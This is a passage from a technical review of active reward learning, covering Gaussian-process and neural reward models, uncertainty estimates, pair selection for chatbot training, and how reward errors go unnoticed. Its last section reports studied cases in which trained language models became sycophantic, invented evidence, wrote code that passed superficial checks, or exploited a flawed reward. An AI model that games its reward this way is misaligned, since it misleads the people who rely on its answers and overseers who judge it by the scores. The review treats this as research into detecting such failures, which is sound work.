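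The comparison with Bayesian optimisation on the arm's 100 controller settings gave both methods the same number of ratings, but not the same number of attempts. Bayesian optimisation needs a rating for every attempt, so after 50 ratings it had made only 50 attempts. The active learner practises on predicted rewards between questions, and its runs lasted hundreds of episodes. If attempts were hard to make and ratings were easy to get, the comparison would be little help in choosing between the methods.

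The method was also compared with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works out a reward function from demonstrations of the task. The arm had to pass through one or two set points. The table shows the average reward of the best policy after a given number of ratings or demonstrations.

| Task | Feedback | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | Ratings | 995 | 999 | 999 |
| One point | Demonstrations | 983 | 977 | 984 |
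| Two points | Ratings | 971 | 998 | 999 |
| Two points | Demonstrations | 994 | 996 | 996 |

Demonstrations did better only when feedback was very scarce and the task was harder, perhaps because one demonstration shows a path through both points while a rating is a single number. Counting a demonstration as equal to a rating favours demonstrations, because they usually take a person more effort. But the demonstrations were also deliberately imperfect, missing the points by up to 0.1 units. The results suggest that ratings can compete with demonstrations on simple tasks, which is roughly what Daniel and colleagues claim.

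### The real hand

For the grasping trials, Daniel and colleagues used a robot arm with a five-fingered hand. The object was a cardboard box, 7.5 by 5.5 by 2 centimetres, with metal bars inside that brought its weight to about 350 grams. The robot would drop the box if it gripped too weakly, and it could not succeed by crushing the cardboard. Each trial had ten batches of 15 grasps.

There was no true reward to measure success against, so the researchers scored the grasps after the trials and never gave the scores to the robot. A grasp scored −1 if the box stayed on the table or slipped when somebody nudged it, 0 if the grip was firm but the box had tilted, and 1 if the grip was firm and the box was upright.

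The robot learned to make good grasps in all three trials. The expert gave six ratings in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third, a total of 45 ratings for 450 grasps. The robot also repeated the chosen grasps for the expert, which added 45 more grasps.

The third trial needed so many ratings because the end joint of the thumb failed. Performance rose quickly, then dropped after about 80 grasps, when the robot could no longer produce the grip it had learned. It began trying other grips, whose fingertip forces were unlike any the expert had rated. The GP's variance was high for these grasps, so the robot asked the expert for more ratings. It eventually found a grip that worked without the joint.

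An uncertainty-based rule ought to behave this way, and a rule that stopped for good after a fixed number of questions would have left the robot with an outdated reward model. Daniel and colleagues conclude that their approach is robust to sudden changes, but one accidental broken thumb is limited evidence for that.

With the hand-written reward based on total fingertip force, the robot could lift the box reliably by the end of two of the three trials. In the third, it lifted the box in ten of the last 15 grasps. It never learned to keep the box upright. The learned reward used the same force measurements, so its advantage came from the ratings, from which the GP learned which patterns of force went with a level box. The researchers call their hand-written formula naive, and it didn't include orientation, which the scoring rewards. A more carefully designed formula might have narrowed the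 gap, though they point out that orientation is hard to express in terms of force.

The pestle in the transfer test was 18 centimetres long and thicker at one end. The robot started with a new policy but kept the reward model from the first box trial, so the six ratings from that trial were enough for about 300 grasps of two objects. The robot learned to grasp the pestle reliably. However, there was only one pestle trial, and the pestle was similar in size to the box, so the result is weak evidence about objects that need a different kind of grip.

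Daniel and colleagues state in the 2015 paper that they were themselves the experts in the real robot trials. They knew how the reward model worked and what it could measure, and presumably rated more consistently than a stranger would. They leave tests with non-expert users to future work. The hand trials also had no version that asked about random grasps, so they show that a few ratings can be enough, but not that the acquisition function picked the right grasps to ask about.

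### Choosing a threshold

Both groups tried several thresholds in simulation before their live trials. The table puts those results beside the settings they used with people.

| Setting | Questions asked | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, κ = 1.3 | taken as the baseline | as good as with lower settings |
| Simulated arm, κ = 1.5 | about half the baseline | moderately worse |
| Simulated arm, κ = 2 | not stated | starting to fall |
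| Real hand, κ = 3 | 6 and 12 in 150 grasps, 27 with the thumb fault | good grasps in all three trials |
| Simulated calls, λ = 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75 | slightly fewer than at 0.85 | slower learning than at 0.85 |
| Live calls, λ = 0.85 | about 150 in 850 calls | 90.9% rated successful |

Daniel and colleagues say they used the simulated results to set the parameters for the real hand. Yet the κ of 3 they chose for the hand is well beyond the range that worked on the simulated arm, under either of their two definitions of the ratio. When they changed κ by an order of magnitude, the arm failed to learn.

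One possible explanation is that the arm needs a more accurate reward model than the hand. The simulated expert's errors had a standard deviation of 20 points, so with a κ of 1.3 the arm stops asking once the model's standard deviation falls below 26 points, or 0.26 units of distance. With a κ of 2, it stops at 40 points, or 0.4 units. Errors of this size matter because the arm has to reach an exact position. The hand only has to find the right kind of grip, and an expert using a scale from −1000 to 1000 might put hundreds of points between a level box and a tilted one. If so, a much coarser reward model would be good enough for the hand.

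This suggests a way to choose κ for a new task. The expert rates a dozen or so episodes twice, without seeing the earlier ratings, and the designer estimates the noise from how much the two ratings differ. The designer then chooses the smallest difference in quality worth learning about and divides it by the noise. If repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 50 points and differences under 100 points don't matter, κ should be about 2.

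Su's thesis, unlike the papers, explains why the dialogue system used a threshold of 0.85. Of the four values he tried, 0.85 gave the fastest learning, and the number of questions hardly differed between them. But 0.85 was also the highest value he tried, so the range was too narrow, and 0.9 or 0.95 might have been better still. By the earlier calculation, a threshold of 0.85 amounts to a penalty of 3 points per question, while the lowest value, 0.55, amounts to a penalty of 9. It is not surprising that such a large penalty slowed learning.

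A designer should therefore widen the range until extra questions stop improving the policy, and then choose a slightly cautious setting, because asking too few questions is worse than asking too many. On the arm, a κ of 1.3 instead of 1.5 doubled the questions, but with a κ that was far too high, the arm never learned the task. The designer should also fix the threshold before the main trial, because picking the best of several settings after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is.

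A new dialogue trial could separate the effects that Su and colleagues could not by comparing five versions of the service:

1. It asks every caller and uses the answers unchanged as rewards.
2. It asks every caller, adds the answers to the GP, and uses the GP's predictions as rewards.
3. It asks callers chosen at random and uses the GP's predictions as rewards.
4. It asks the first 150 callers, then stops, and uses the GP's predictions as rewards.
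5. It asks when the GP is uncertain and uses the GP's predictions as rewards.

The gap between versions 1 and 2 measures how much smoothing out wrong answers helps. Version 2 has to use the GP's prediction even for a caller who has just answered, because using each answer unchanged would give the same rewards as version 1.

The gap between versions 3 and 5 measures the benefit of choosing questions. For a fair comparison, version 3 should ask as many questions as version 5 in each block of 50 calls, because an active system asks most of its questions early and a random one would otherwise spread them evenly. Version 4 tests whether the uncertainty estimate is useful. If asking 150 callers in a row works equally well, then until something breaks, the threshold is an unnecessary complication.

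Three policies per version would be too few. If policies trained the same way vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the researchers score each on 350 calls, they would need about 12 policies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. At 850 calls per policy, that is about 10,000 calls per version. Most teams would have to run the five-way comparison on a simulator with realistic rates of wrong answers, and save live callers for a smaller trial in which the service actually stays silent when it has no question to ask. Only that trial could show whether callers complain less, hang up less often, or answer more carefully when they are rarely asked.

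## Doing the same with large neural reward models

The robot's GP learned from at most 27 ratings in a trial, and the restaurant service's GP learned from about 150 answers, each attached to 64 numbers. Chatbot developers fit neural reward models to tens or hundreds of thousands of judgements about pieces of text. An ordinary network predicts a single number with no variance, so to choose questions by uncertainty, developers need a substitute for the variance that a GP provides automatically.

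### Why an exact GP strains

In *RewardUQ*, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on three public collections of comparisons between chatbot responses, containing about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The kind of GP that Bıyık and colleagues used would need a table with two rows per comparison, or 124,000 rows for the smallest collection. Storing that table would take about 120 gigabytes, and factorising it once would take about 320 trillion operations. A large computer can do this once, but an active learner has to redo it after every batch of answers. For the largest collection, the table alone would take 2.4 terabytes.

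Approximations can reduce this computation, so the inputs are the harder problem. The squared exponential kernel needs a distance between episodes, and simple distances between raw texts or images barely reflect how similar their content is. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. Ten small video frames of a robot contain 211,680 numbers (Zhou and Biyik, 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*). A slight movement of the camera changes most of them, even if the robot does the same thing.

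A pretrained network can convert text into hundreds or thousands of features that reflect its meaning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists representations ranging from 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. With so many features, the distances between points become similar. If the features were independent bell-curve variables, the distances between random pairs of points would vary by about 9% with 64 features and by only 1% with 4,096. A kernel with one length scale would then give almost every pair of responses the same similarity. Real features are correlated, which makes the effect milder. Still, ten features were enough to make the GP do worse than a linear model in Bıyık and colleagues' swimmer test.

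A neural reward model doesn't need a distance. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that produces a single reward $r$, and adjust the weights until the rewards fit people's choices. They usually assume that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\left(r(A)-r(B)\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Its S-curve has nearly the same shape as the probit curve.

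### Ensembles and dropout

The most common substitute for the GP's variance is an *ensemble*. Developers train several networks from different random starting points and use the standard deviation of their predictions as the measure of uncertainty. The predictions should be similar for responses like those in the training data and differ for others.

Training many copies of a large language model would take a lot of computation, so the copies usually share most of their weights. Yang and colleagues tested one version that puts 20 small networks on top of a single frozen language model, and another that trains eight *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights inside the language model.

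Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so one network might score every response 5 points higher than another. The standard deviation would count this as disagreement. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise each network for rewards that drift away from zero. They also penalise it for moving far from its random starting point, because if all the networks converged on the same solution, there would be no disagreement left to measure.

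*Dropout* needs only one network. The system switches off a random selection of the network's units, makes a prediction, and repeats this perhaps 20 times with different selections. The spread of the predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate. This takes little compute, but researchers dispute how well the spread reflects gaps in what the network has learned.

### A Bayesian linear layer is a GP

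The third substitute keeps the language model frozen and puts a probability distribution over only the last layer's weights. The reward is $r=\theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the vector the language model produces for a response. Each weight in $\theta$ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$.

Any two rewards are then weighted sums of the same random weights, so they follow a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance

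$$\text{Cov}\left(r(z),r(z')\right)=\frac{z^\top z'}{\lambda}$$

That satisfies the definition of a GP with kernel $z^\top z'/\lambda$, so Yang and colleagues' linear layer is a GP, though they don't describe it as one. Its inputs are language-model representations. The restaurant service's GP-SARSA uses the same kernel, up to scale, to compare belief states.

Each comparison adds evidence about the difference $d$ between the two responses' representations. Collecting this evidence in a matrix gives the uncertainty for a new response:

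$$H=\lambda I+\sum_i w_i\,d_i d_i^\top,\qquad u(z)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$$

The weight $w_i$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the answer. Before any comparisons, $H$ is $\lambda I$, and $u^2$ equals the kernel's prior variance, $z^\top z/\lambda$.

Suppose each representation has two numbers, λ is 1, and there has been one comparison, with a weight of 1, between responses that differ only by 1 in the first number. Then $H$ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The uncertainty for a response at (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.71, while a response at (0, 1) keeps an uncertainty of 1 because the comparison gave no information about the second number. For a response at (3, 0), the uncertainty is 2.12. Uncertainty keeps growing in proportion to the size of $z$ with a linear kernel, whereas it levels off far from the data with a squared exponential kernel.

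$H$ has one row per feature, so it stays the same size as labels are added. With 4,096 features it has about 17 million entries, and adding a comparison takes a few tens of millions of operations. Yang and colleagues make this update possible by setting every $w_i$ to 1, because the true weights change whenever θ does. The true weights are never above 0.25, so setting them to 1 overstates the information in each comparison at least fourfold. Where the comparisons outweigh the prior, the resulting uncertainty is at most half of what the full formula would give.

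The linear layer also depends entirely on the frozen features. If the language model represents a correct proof and a subtly wrong one with almost the same numbers, the layer gives them almost the same reward, and the calculated uncertainty about the difference between the two rewards is close to zero.

### Early results against random questions

Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots using comparisons between short clips of behaviour. They asked about the clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. Clarke (2019) reports in an Oxford master's dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, that choosing questions this way beat choosing them at random on some tasks, made no difference on others, and sometimes hurt performance. Christiano and colleagues blamed the mixed results on their crude measure of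 uncertainty. Later work on the same system left out the active selection of questions.

Clarke looked for the cause using CartPole, a simple task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. A program answered the questions using the true reward. Choosing ten comparisons at a time did worse than choosing them one by one, probably because the ten were too alike. Retraining the reward model from scratch after each batch helped, but it helped just as much when the questions were chosen at random. With both improvements, none of four acquisition functions did significantly better than random choice, and replacing the ensemble with dropout made no difference.

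The uncertainty estimates did contain some information. When Clarke filled half the pool with copies of one comparison, random choice wasted questions on the copies and did badly, while BALD did about as well as before. The more likely explanation for the original result is that CartPole was too easy. About 30 answers were enough to learn it, and a network's uncertainty estimates tend to be poor with so few answers.

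In a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, by contrast, active choice needed fewer answers than random choice, though Clarke ran each method only three times. About 95% of the clips from random behaviour included neither the goal nor the lava, so randomly chosen questions were usually uninformative. Clarke concluded that active choice helps when the reward takes many answers to learn and informative clips are uncommon but still present in the pool of clips to choose from.

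Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used an ensemble of reward models that all started from the same language model. Choosing text comparisons by the ensemble's uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the reward models were too similar for their disagreements to be useful.

### Testing the uncertainty itself

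These experiments tested uncertainty estimates only through their effect on active learning, whereas Yang and colleagues tested the estimates directly. They compared the ensemble of small networks, the ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear layer. They used Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, but ran the adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on the three collections and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known answers.

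Each method gives every response an interval, its predicted reward plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues call a prediction *confident* if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The *confident-but-false rate* is the share of all test pairs for which the prediction is confident but ranks the wrong response higher. These errors are the most harmful for active learning because the system would not ask for feedback on those pairs.

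Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident about 60 of those, and it is also confident about 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its confident-but-false rate is 5%. To rank the methods, Yang and colleagues combine the counts of confident true predictions ($CT$), confident false ones ($CF$), all true ones ($T$) and all false ones ($F$):

$$\frac{CT}{T+0.2F}-\frac{CF}{F+0.2T}$$

The example scores 60/84 − 5/36, or 0.58.

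The other main measure, *expected calibration error*, groups predictions into bins by predicted probability. In each bin, it takes the gap between the average predicted probability and how often the predicted event happened. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If the predictions in one bin average 70% and the event happened 60% of the time, that bin's gap is 10 percentage points.

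A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. Yang and colleagues count every pair in both orders, so a model that predicts 50% for everything has a calibration error of zero. The smaller networks did tend to predict probabilities near 50%. Calibration error was mostly below 0.10 for all four methods, so it did little to distinguish them.

The Bayesian linear layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three collections. Scores improved less and less as the language models grew, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. The methods' shares of confident predictions partly reflect the choice of multiplier, because the intervals extended two standard deviations each way for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout, but only half of one for the linear layer.

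The starting network made the biggest difference. Some of the language models had only general training, while others, from the Skywork series, had already been tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The linear layer and the small networks, which use frozen features, did much better with the Skywork models. With general-purpose models, they did worse than dropout and the adapters, which adjust the features during training.

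The Skywork archive serves the same purpose as the restaurant service's archive of 8,565 calls, but it is much larger and came with labels. A developer who starts from a tuned network may need few new comparisons because others have already collected millions. This could help much less with a language or specialist subject that those comparisons don't cover.

### Filtering in a small subspace

Zhou and Biyik wanted a neural reward model that could learn from one answer at a time without retraining. Their method, PreferenceEKF, relies on the finding that a network with thousands of weights can often learn a task by changing those weights along only a few hundred directions.

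1. The system trains a small network on eight comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. It finds the 200 main directions in which the weights moved. Any point in this *subspace* corresponds to a complete network.
3. It starts with a bell-curve distribution over the 200 coordinates.
4. After each answer, it updates the distribution with an *extended Kalman filter*, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter replaces the S-curve with a straight line near the current estimate, so that the result is a bell curve again.
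5. To choose the next question, it draws 100 networks from the distribution and picks the pair of episodes with the highest information gain, the score that Bıyık and colleagues used for the mini-golf robot.

For a task with 17 inputs, the network has about 5,400 weights. A full table of their covariances would have 29 million entries, while the table for the subspace has 40,000. The filter also uses only the latest answer, whereas the other methods in the comparison retrain on every answer so far. A full run with 60 questions took 12 minutes, compared with about an hour for an ensemble of five and 13 hours for the slowest method.

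The experiments covered 12 tasks, in which simulated robots walked, twirled a pen or moved through a maze. Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF, the ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation for the whole network, and slow but accurate sampling for the last layer. A program answered the questions and gave the wrong answer roughly 5% to 15% of the time. Each method ran 12 times per task with chosen questions and 12 times with random ones.

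The table shows how much choosing by information gain raised the reward model's average quality over the 60 questions. Quality here is the log-likelihood of new answers, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the answers that occur.

| Method | Chosen minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
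| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer | +0.03 | below 0.001 |

Choosing the questions helped three of the five methods clearly but made no significant difference to PreferenceEKF or dropout. Information gain was the best acquisition function tested. When Zhou and Biyik chose questions by disagreement between the sampled networks, or by how unpredictable the answer was, some methods did worse than with random questions.

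How a method learned from each answer mattered more than which questions it asked. When both methods chose their questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, but choosing questions instead of asking random ones added only about 0.01 to its score. Even with random questions, PreferenceEKF scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with chosen ones. Su and colleagues similarly attributed the GP's lead in the dialogue trial to its smoothing of callers' answers.

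The ensemble did poorly partly because it was small. In a smaller test, an ensemble of five gave new answers a typical probability of 60%, and an ensemble of 100 gave them 73%. PreferenceEKF reached about 80% with five sampled networks. An ensemble of 100 is slow to train even when the networks are tiny, and training 100 separate large language models would be infeasible.

Better reward models did not lead to better policies. Zhou and Biyik used each reward model to label recorded episodes, then trained policies on the labeled episodes. All five methods produced policies that performed about equally well, either matching policies trained on the true reward or doing slightly worse. One possible reason is that some recordings came from skilled performers. A learning algorithm can do well on such data by imitating it, whatever the rewards are.

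Most of these results come from simulated answers. When Zhou and Biyik used crowdsourced comparisons from real people, no method predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They suggest this happened because the people had different preferences, which a single bell curve cannot represent. This was a hard test for PreferenceEKF, which they designed to learn from one person, but chatbot developers nearly always combine many people's answers.

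PreferenceEKF can handle images if a pretrained network first reduces each clip to 512 numbers, but that version began with 150 labelled comparisons instead of eight. Zhou and Biyik say it is still unclear whether the subspace method would work for reward models as large as language models.

### Choosing pairs of chatbot responses

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of active choice. Thirty language models each responded to about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen Skywork model estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. For each prompt, a selection rule then picked two responses for a judge to compare. The system retrained the ensemble after every 64 prompts.

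An example with four responses shows how the rules differ. The predicted rewards are 2 ± 0.2 for response A, 0 ± 1 for B, 0.1 ± 1 for C and −2 ± 0.2 for D. The table gives the probability that the judge prefers the response named first, and the range of that probability as each reward varies within its interval.

| Pair | Probability | Plausible range | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and B | 52% | 13% to 89% | InfoMax: widest range |
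| A and C | 87% | 67% to 96% | MaxMinLCB: the best response and its strongest rival |
| A and D | 98% | 97% to 99% | DeltaUCB: highest upper limit |

InfoMax is pure uncertainty sampling, and it tends to pick uncertain responses with similar predicted rewards. Because it combines two separate intervals, it ignores the correlation between the rewards, so it can pick uninformative pairs of near-identical responses. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality. A related rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random reward for each response from its interval and picks the response with the highest draw, then draws again and picks the response with the lowest.

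Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting comparisons to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot directly to favour the preferred response in each pair. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chatbot's score is an average over tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat.

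| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| A large model against a small one | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Uncertainty sampling did worse than random choice for the chatbot. For the reward model it did 0.019 better, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as a meaningful difference. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap did much better than both methods for the chatbot, and somewhat better for the reward model.

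The advantage for the reward model is less certain than it looks in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the two large-gap methods with five random seeds, the average improvements were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the single result for random choice. They had also tuned the ensemble's settings separately for each active method and each purpose, while random choice has no such settings to tune. The advantage for the chatbot remained, at 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB.

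Judged by information gain, large-gap pairs are poor questions because the system can already predict the answer. They seem to work because DPO learns from the contrast between the two responses, and a clear contrast is less likely to come with a wrong label. The last row of the table is an extreme case. It pairs a response from a model with 32 billion weights with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Without using any judgements, this method produced the best chatbot but by far the worst reward model. It also did much worse when DPO was replaced with either of two alternatives, while DeltaUCB and DRTS stayed among the best methods.

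Melikidze and colleagues claim that active choice gives equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labels. This holds for the chatbot, which outperformed chatbots trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by uncertainty when it was trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs. But a reward model needed 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the complete original collection. The method saves only labels, because it needs 30 responses to each prompt before it can choose two. The project used about 200,000 hours of processor time, including all the comparisons between methods.

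The judge in these experiments was a language model, Qwen 3 235B, which scored each response separately for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. The response with the higher average score was preferred, however small the difference. In a separate check, the model's preferences matched human annotators' 62.7% of the time. People asked to compare two nearly equal responses would contradict each other, and sometimes themselves. That extra noise would mostly affect the close pairs that InfoMax tends to select, so large-gap pairs might have an even greater advantage with human judges, but the experiments don't test this.

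## How wrong rewards go unnoticed and how to check for them

A reward model's mistakes usually go unnoticed because the system relies on the model only when it doesn't ask a person for feedback, which leaves no human rating to compare with the prediction. In the dialogue trial, however, Su and colleagues collected a rating from every caller, so they could check the GP's predictions on the 2,096 calls where the system had used those predictions as rewards.

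| Caller's rating | Calls | GP agreed | GP disagreed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 204 | about 106 | about 98 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Success | 1,892 | 1,892 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

*Precision* is the share of the GP's labels of each kind that callers agreed with, and *recall* is the share of callers' ratings of each kind that the GP matched. Callers agreed with every failure label the GP gave. But the GP labelled only 52% of the failed calls as failures, and the policy received 20 undeserved points for each of the other 98 or so.

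The overall agreement of 95% hides this problem. A program that labelled every call a success would have agreed with callers 90% of the time while missing every failure. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the two recalls, shows the problem more clearly. It is 0.76 for the GP and 0.50 for that program.

Missed failures matter because a policy that already succeeds nine times in ten has little to learn from except its failures. Suppose one extra confirmation question per call cuts failures from 12% to 4%. The question subtracts 1 point but adds 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 points, so it is worth asking. If the GP detects only 52% of failures, the apparent gain falls to 0.83 points, and the policy learns to drop the question.

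The caller may have been wrong in some of the 98 disagreements. In the 2011 trial, callers who tried the simulator-trained policy gave a success rating to 94% of calls that completed the assignment and 68% of calls that did not. At those rates, about half of the 204 "failures" here would have completed the assignment, and about 200 of the "successes" would not have. Su and colleagues report the GP's accuracy only against callers' ratings, so the true number of wrong rewards is unknown.

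### Why a confident error lasts

Su and colleagues attribute the low recall to class imbalance. As the policy improved, successes came to outnumber failures by about nine to one, which biased the GP towards predicting success.

The confidence threshold adds to the problem. A GP that can't tell one call from another but has learned that 91% of calls succeed will predict 91% for every call. That is above the threshold of 0.85, so the service never asks a person for feedback and rewards every failure. A fixed threshold therefore gives little protection once the policy's success rate exceeds it, as happened in this trial. Keeping the threshold (λ) above the current success rate would help, but the service would ask more questions.

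Only 5% of the calls that the service counted as successes had failed. A threshold of 0.85 allows for up to 15%, so the errors don't show that the GP was overconfident.

Predictions that are confident but wrong are usually called *unknown unknowns*. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) points out that they are especially harmful because people take the fewest precautions against them. In active reward learning, they also tend to persist. The GP learns only from calls that the caller has answered about, and the system doesn't ask when the GP is confident, so the error goes uncorrected and is repeated on the next similar call. The undeserved reward also makes the policy repeat the behaviour, which produces more calls of the same kind.

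The loop would be stronger if the GP also trained on its own predictions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call this a "positive self-labeling loop" in *EvoHIL*. Their robot arms learn tasks such as inserting a USB plug, and a classifier predicts from camera images when the robot has succeeded. To break the loop, they count an image as a positive example only if a person explicitly confirms success. If the classifier predicts success and nobody confirms it, they add the image to the training data as a provisional negative.

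This prevents false successes from reinforcing themselves, but it also mislabels real successes that the person didn't confirm. The dialogue system avoids both problems by leaving calls where it didn't ask for feedback out of the GP's data. However, the GP's rewards still shape the policy, which in turn affects the calls the GP later learns from.

### Callers who are wrong in the same direction

The GP can average out scattered rating mistakes, but if people consistently rate a certain kind of failure as a success, more ratings only reduce the GP's uncertainty around a wrong reward estimate.

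A correct reward would be 20 points higher for a complete call than for an incomplete one. At the 2011 rates, a reward based on callers' answers is only 20 × (0.94 − 0.68) = 5.2 points higher on average. If supplying the missing information takes six more turns, the policy gets a higher average reward by leaving it out.

The visible sign of wrong rewards is a gap between callers' ratings and an independent check. Gašić and colleagues found that the two measures moved together early in the 2011 trial and diverged around call 1,500. Success rates also rose and fell in a slow cycle instead of settling. Speech recognition became less accurate later in the trial, but this didn't explain why the two measures disagreed.

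Language models show the same pattern on a larger scale. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human preferences raised people's assessment of a model's performance by 9.4, while its score against the correct answers fell by 1.8. The model had learned to invent evidence, make consistent but fallacious arguments, and write unreadable code that passed superficial checks.

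Optimisation can turn a mild bias into a strong one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse models that agree with a user's false belief. If raters favour agreement, the reward model learns to score it higher. Training then weights responses exponentially by reward, as REPS does with grasps, and the number that multiplies the reward inside the exponential is the strength of optimisation.

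Suppose a model starts by agreeing with false beliefs 30% of the time, and every agreeing response gets 1 point more reward than every correction. After training at a strength of 1, the model agrees 54% of the time, and at a strength of 3, 90% of the time. If the model almost never agrees at the start, training has little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they examined. They proposed subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. This works only for a bias that has already been identified and can be measured.

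### Different calls with the same numbers

A reward model can also fail even when raters are honest, if its episode representation puts good and bad episodes close together. In Su and colleagues' plot of real calls, most failures that lasted more than 15 turns sat near one another, so the scattered failures were mainly shorter ones. Successes averaged fewer than ten turns. The GP therefore probably caught long failures and missed short ones, although the published figures don't break down its errors by length.

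A failed call surrounded by fifty successful ones has low variance because the GP has plenty of ratings nearby, so the failure can't be detected from the variance. More ratings won't help much either, since nothing in the numbers separates the failure from its neighbours.

When the representation is missing relevant information, calls with nearly identical numbers often have opposite ratings. Careless answers produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, a designer can pay callers to carry out preset assignments and have a program check whether each call met its assignment. If some calls did and others with nearly identical numbers didn't, the representation is missing something. The designer can then add a feature, such as whether the caller had to repeat a request.

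A representation can also stop working when the surroundings change. Zhang and colleagues changed the scene twice while a robot arm was learning to push candy. The balanced accuracy of a fixed success classifier, measured against people's confirmations, fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The accuracy of a classifier that kept learning from new confirmations dropped after each change but recovered, ending at about 96%. The comparison comes from a single training run, and the test images came from the same growing collection as the training data, so the 96% is probably too high.

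### A policy that moves towards the errors

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary episodes and still mislead a policy, because training pushes the policy towards episodes with the highest predicted rewards. Liu and colleagues stress that the model needs to be accurate on the episodes that optimisation leads to, and that good results on old data don't guarantee this.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. Two have a probability of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a trick with a probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4. A flawed reward model scores the three outputs 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Reward and quality are positively correlated on the original mix of outputs, so a routine test would not reveal the flaw.

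The next table uses these numbers to work out what happens as optimisation gets stronger.

| Strength of optimisation | Probability of the trick | Average predicted reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The predicted reward rises throughout, while the true quality rises and then collapses, so a team that monitored only the predicted reward would see steady progress.

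*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In response, the language model began apologising persistently, and training collapsed.

Even reward errors that are random and average zero can lead to a bad policy. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three options with noisy reward estimates, and 39% of the time, a policy trained on those estimates did worse than choosing at random.

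Since the restaurant service asks about calls unlike any that people have rated, drift is most dangerous there when the new calls look familiar.

A reward model can also stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested this by training a small language model on questions with known answers and checking the reward against the answer key for all 25,600 responses in each run. The paper's reward model had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for another judge built on the same network. Its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them didn't widen during training. This is the right way to test it, because the responses came from the changing policy, not a fixed benchmark. Most systems that learn from people have no answer key, so they need a sample of human judgements.

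### Raters who want different things

Some raters disagree because they want different things, not because they are careless or biased. One caller may count a call as a success once they have the name of a restaurant, while another also expects the postcode. A single reward model learns the average of their ratings. If 60% of raters prefer one behaviour and 40% prefer another, enough ratings will make the model certain of that split, and the policy will give everyone the behaviour the majority prefers.

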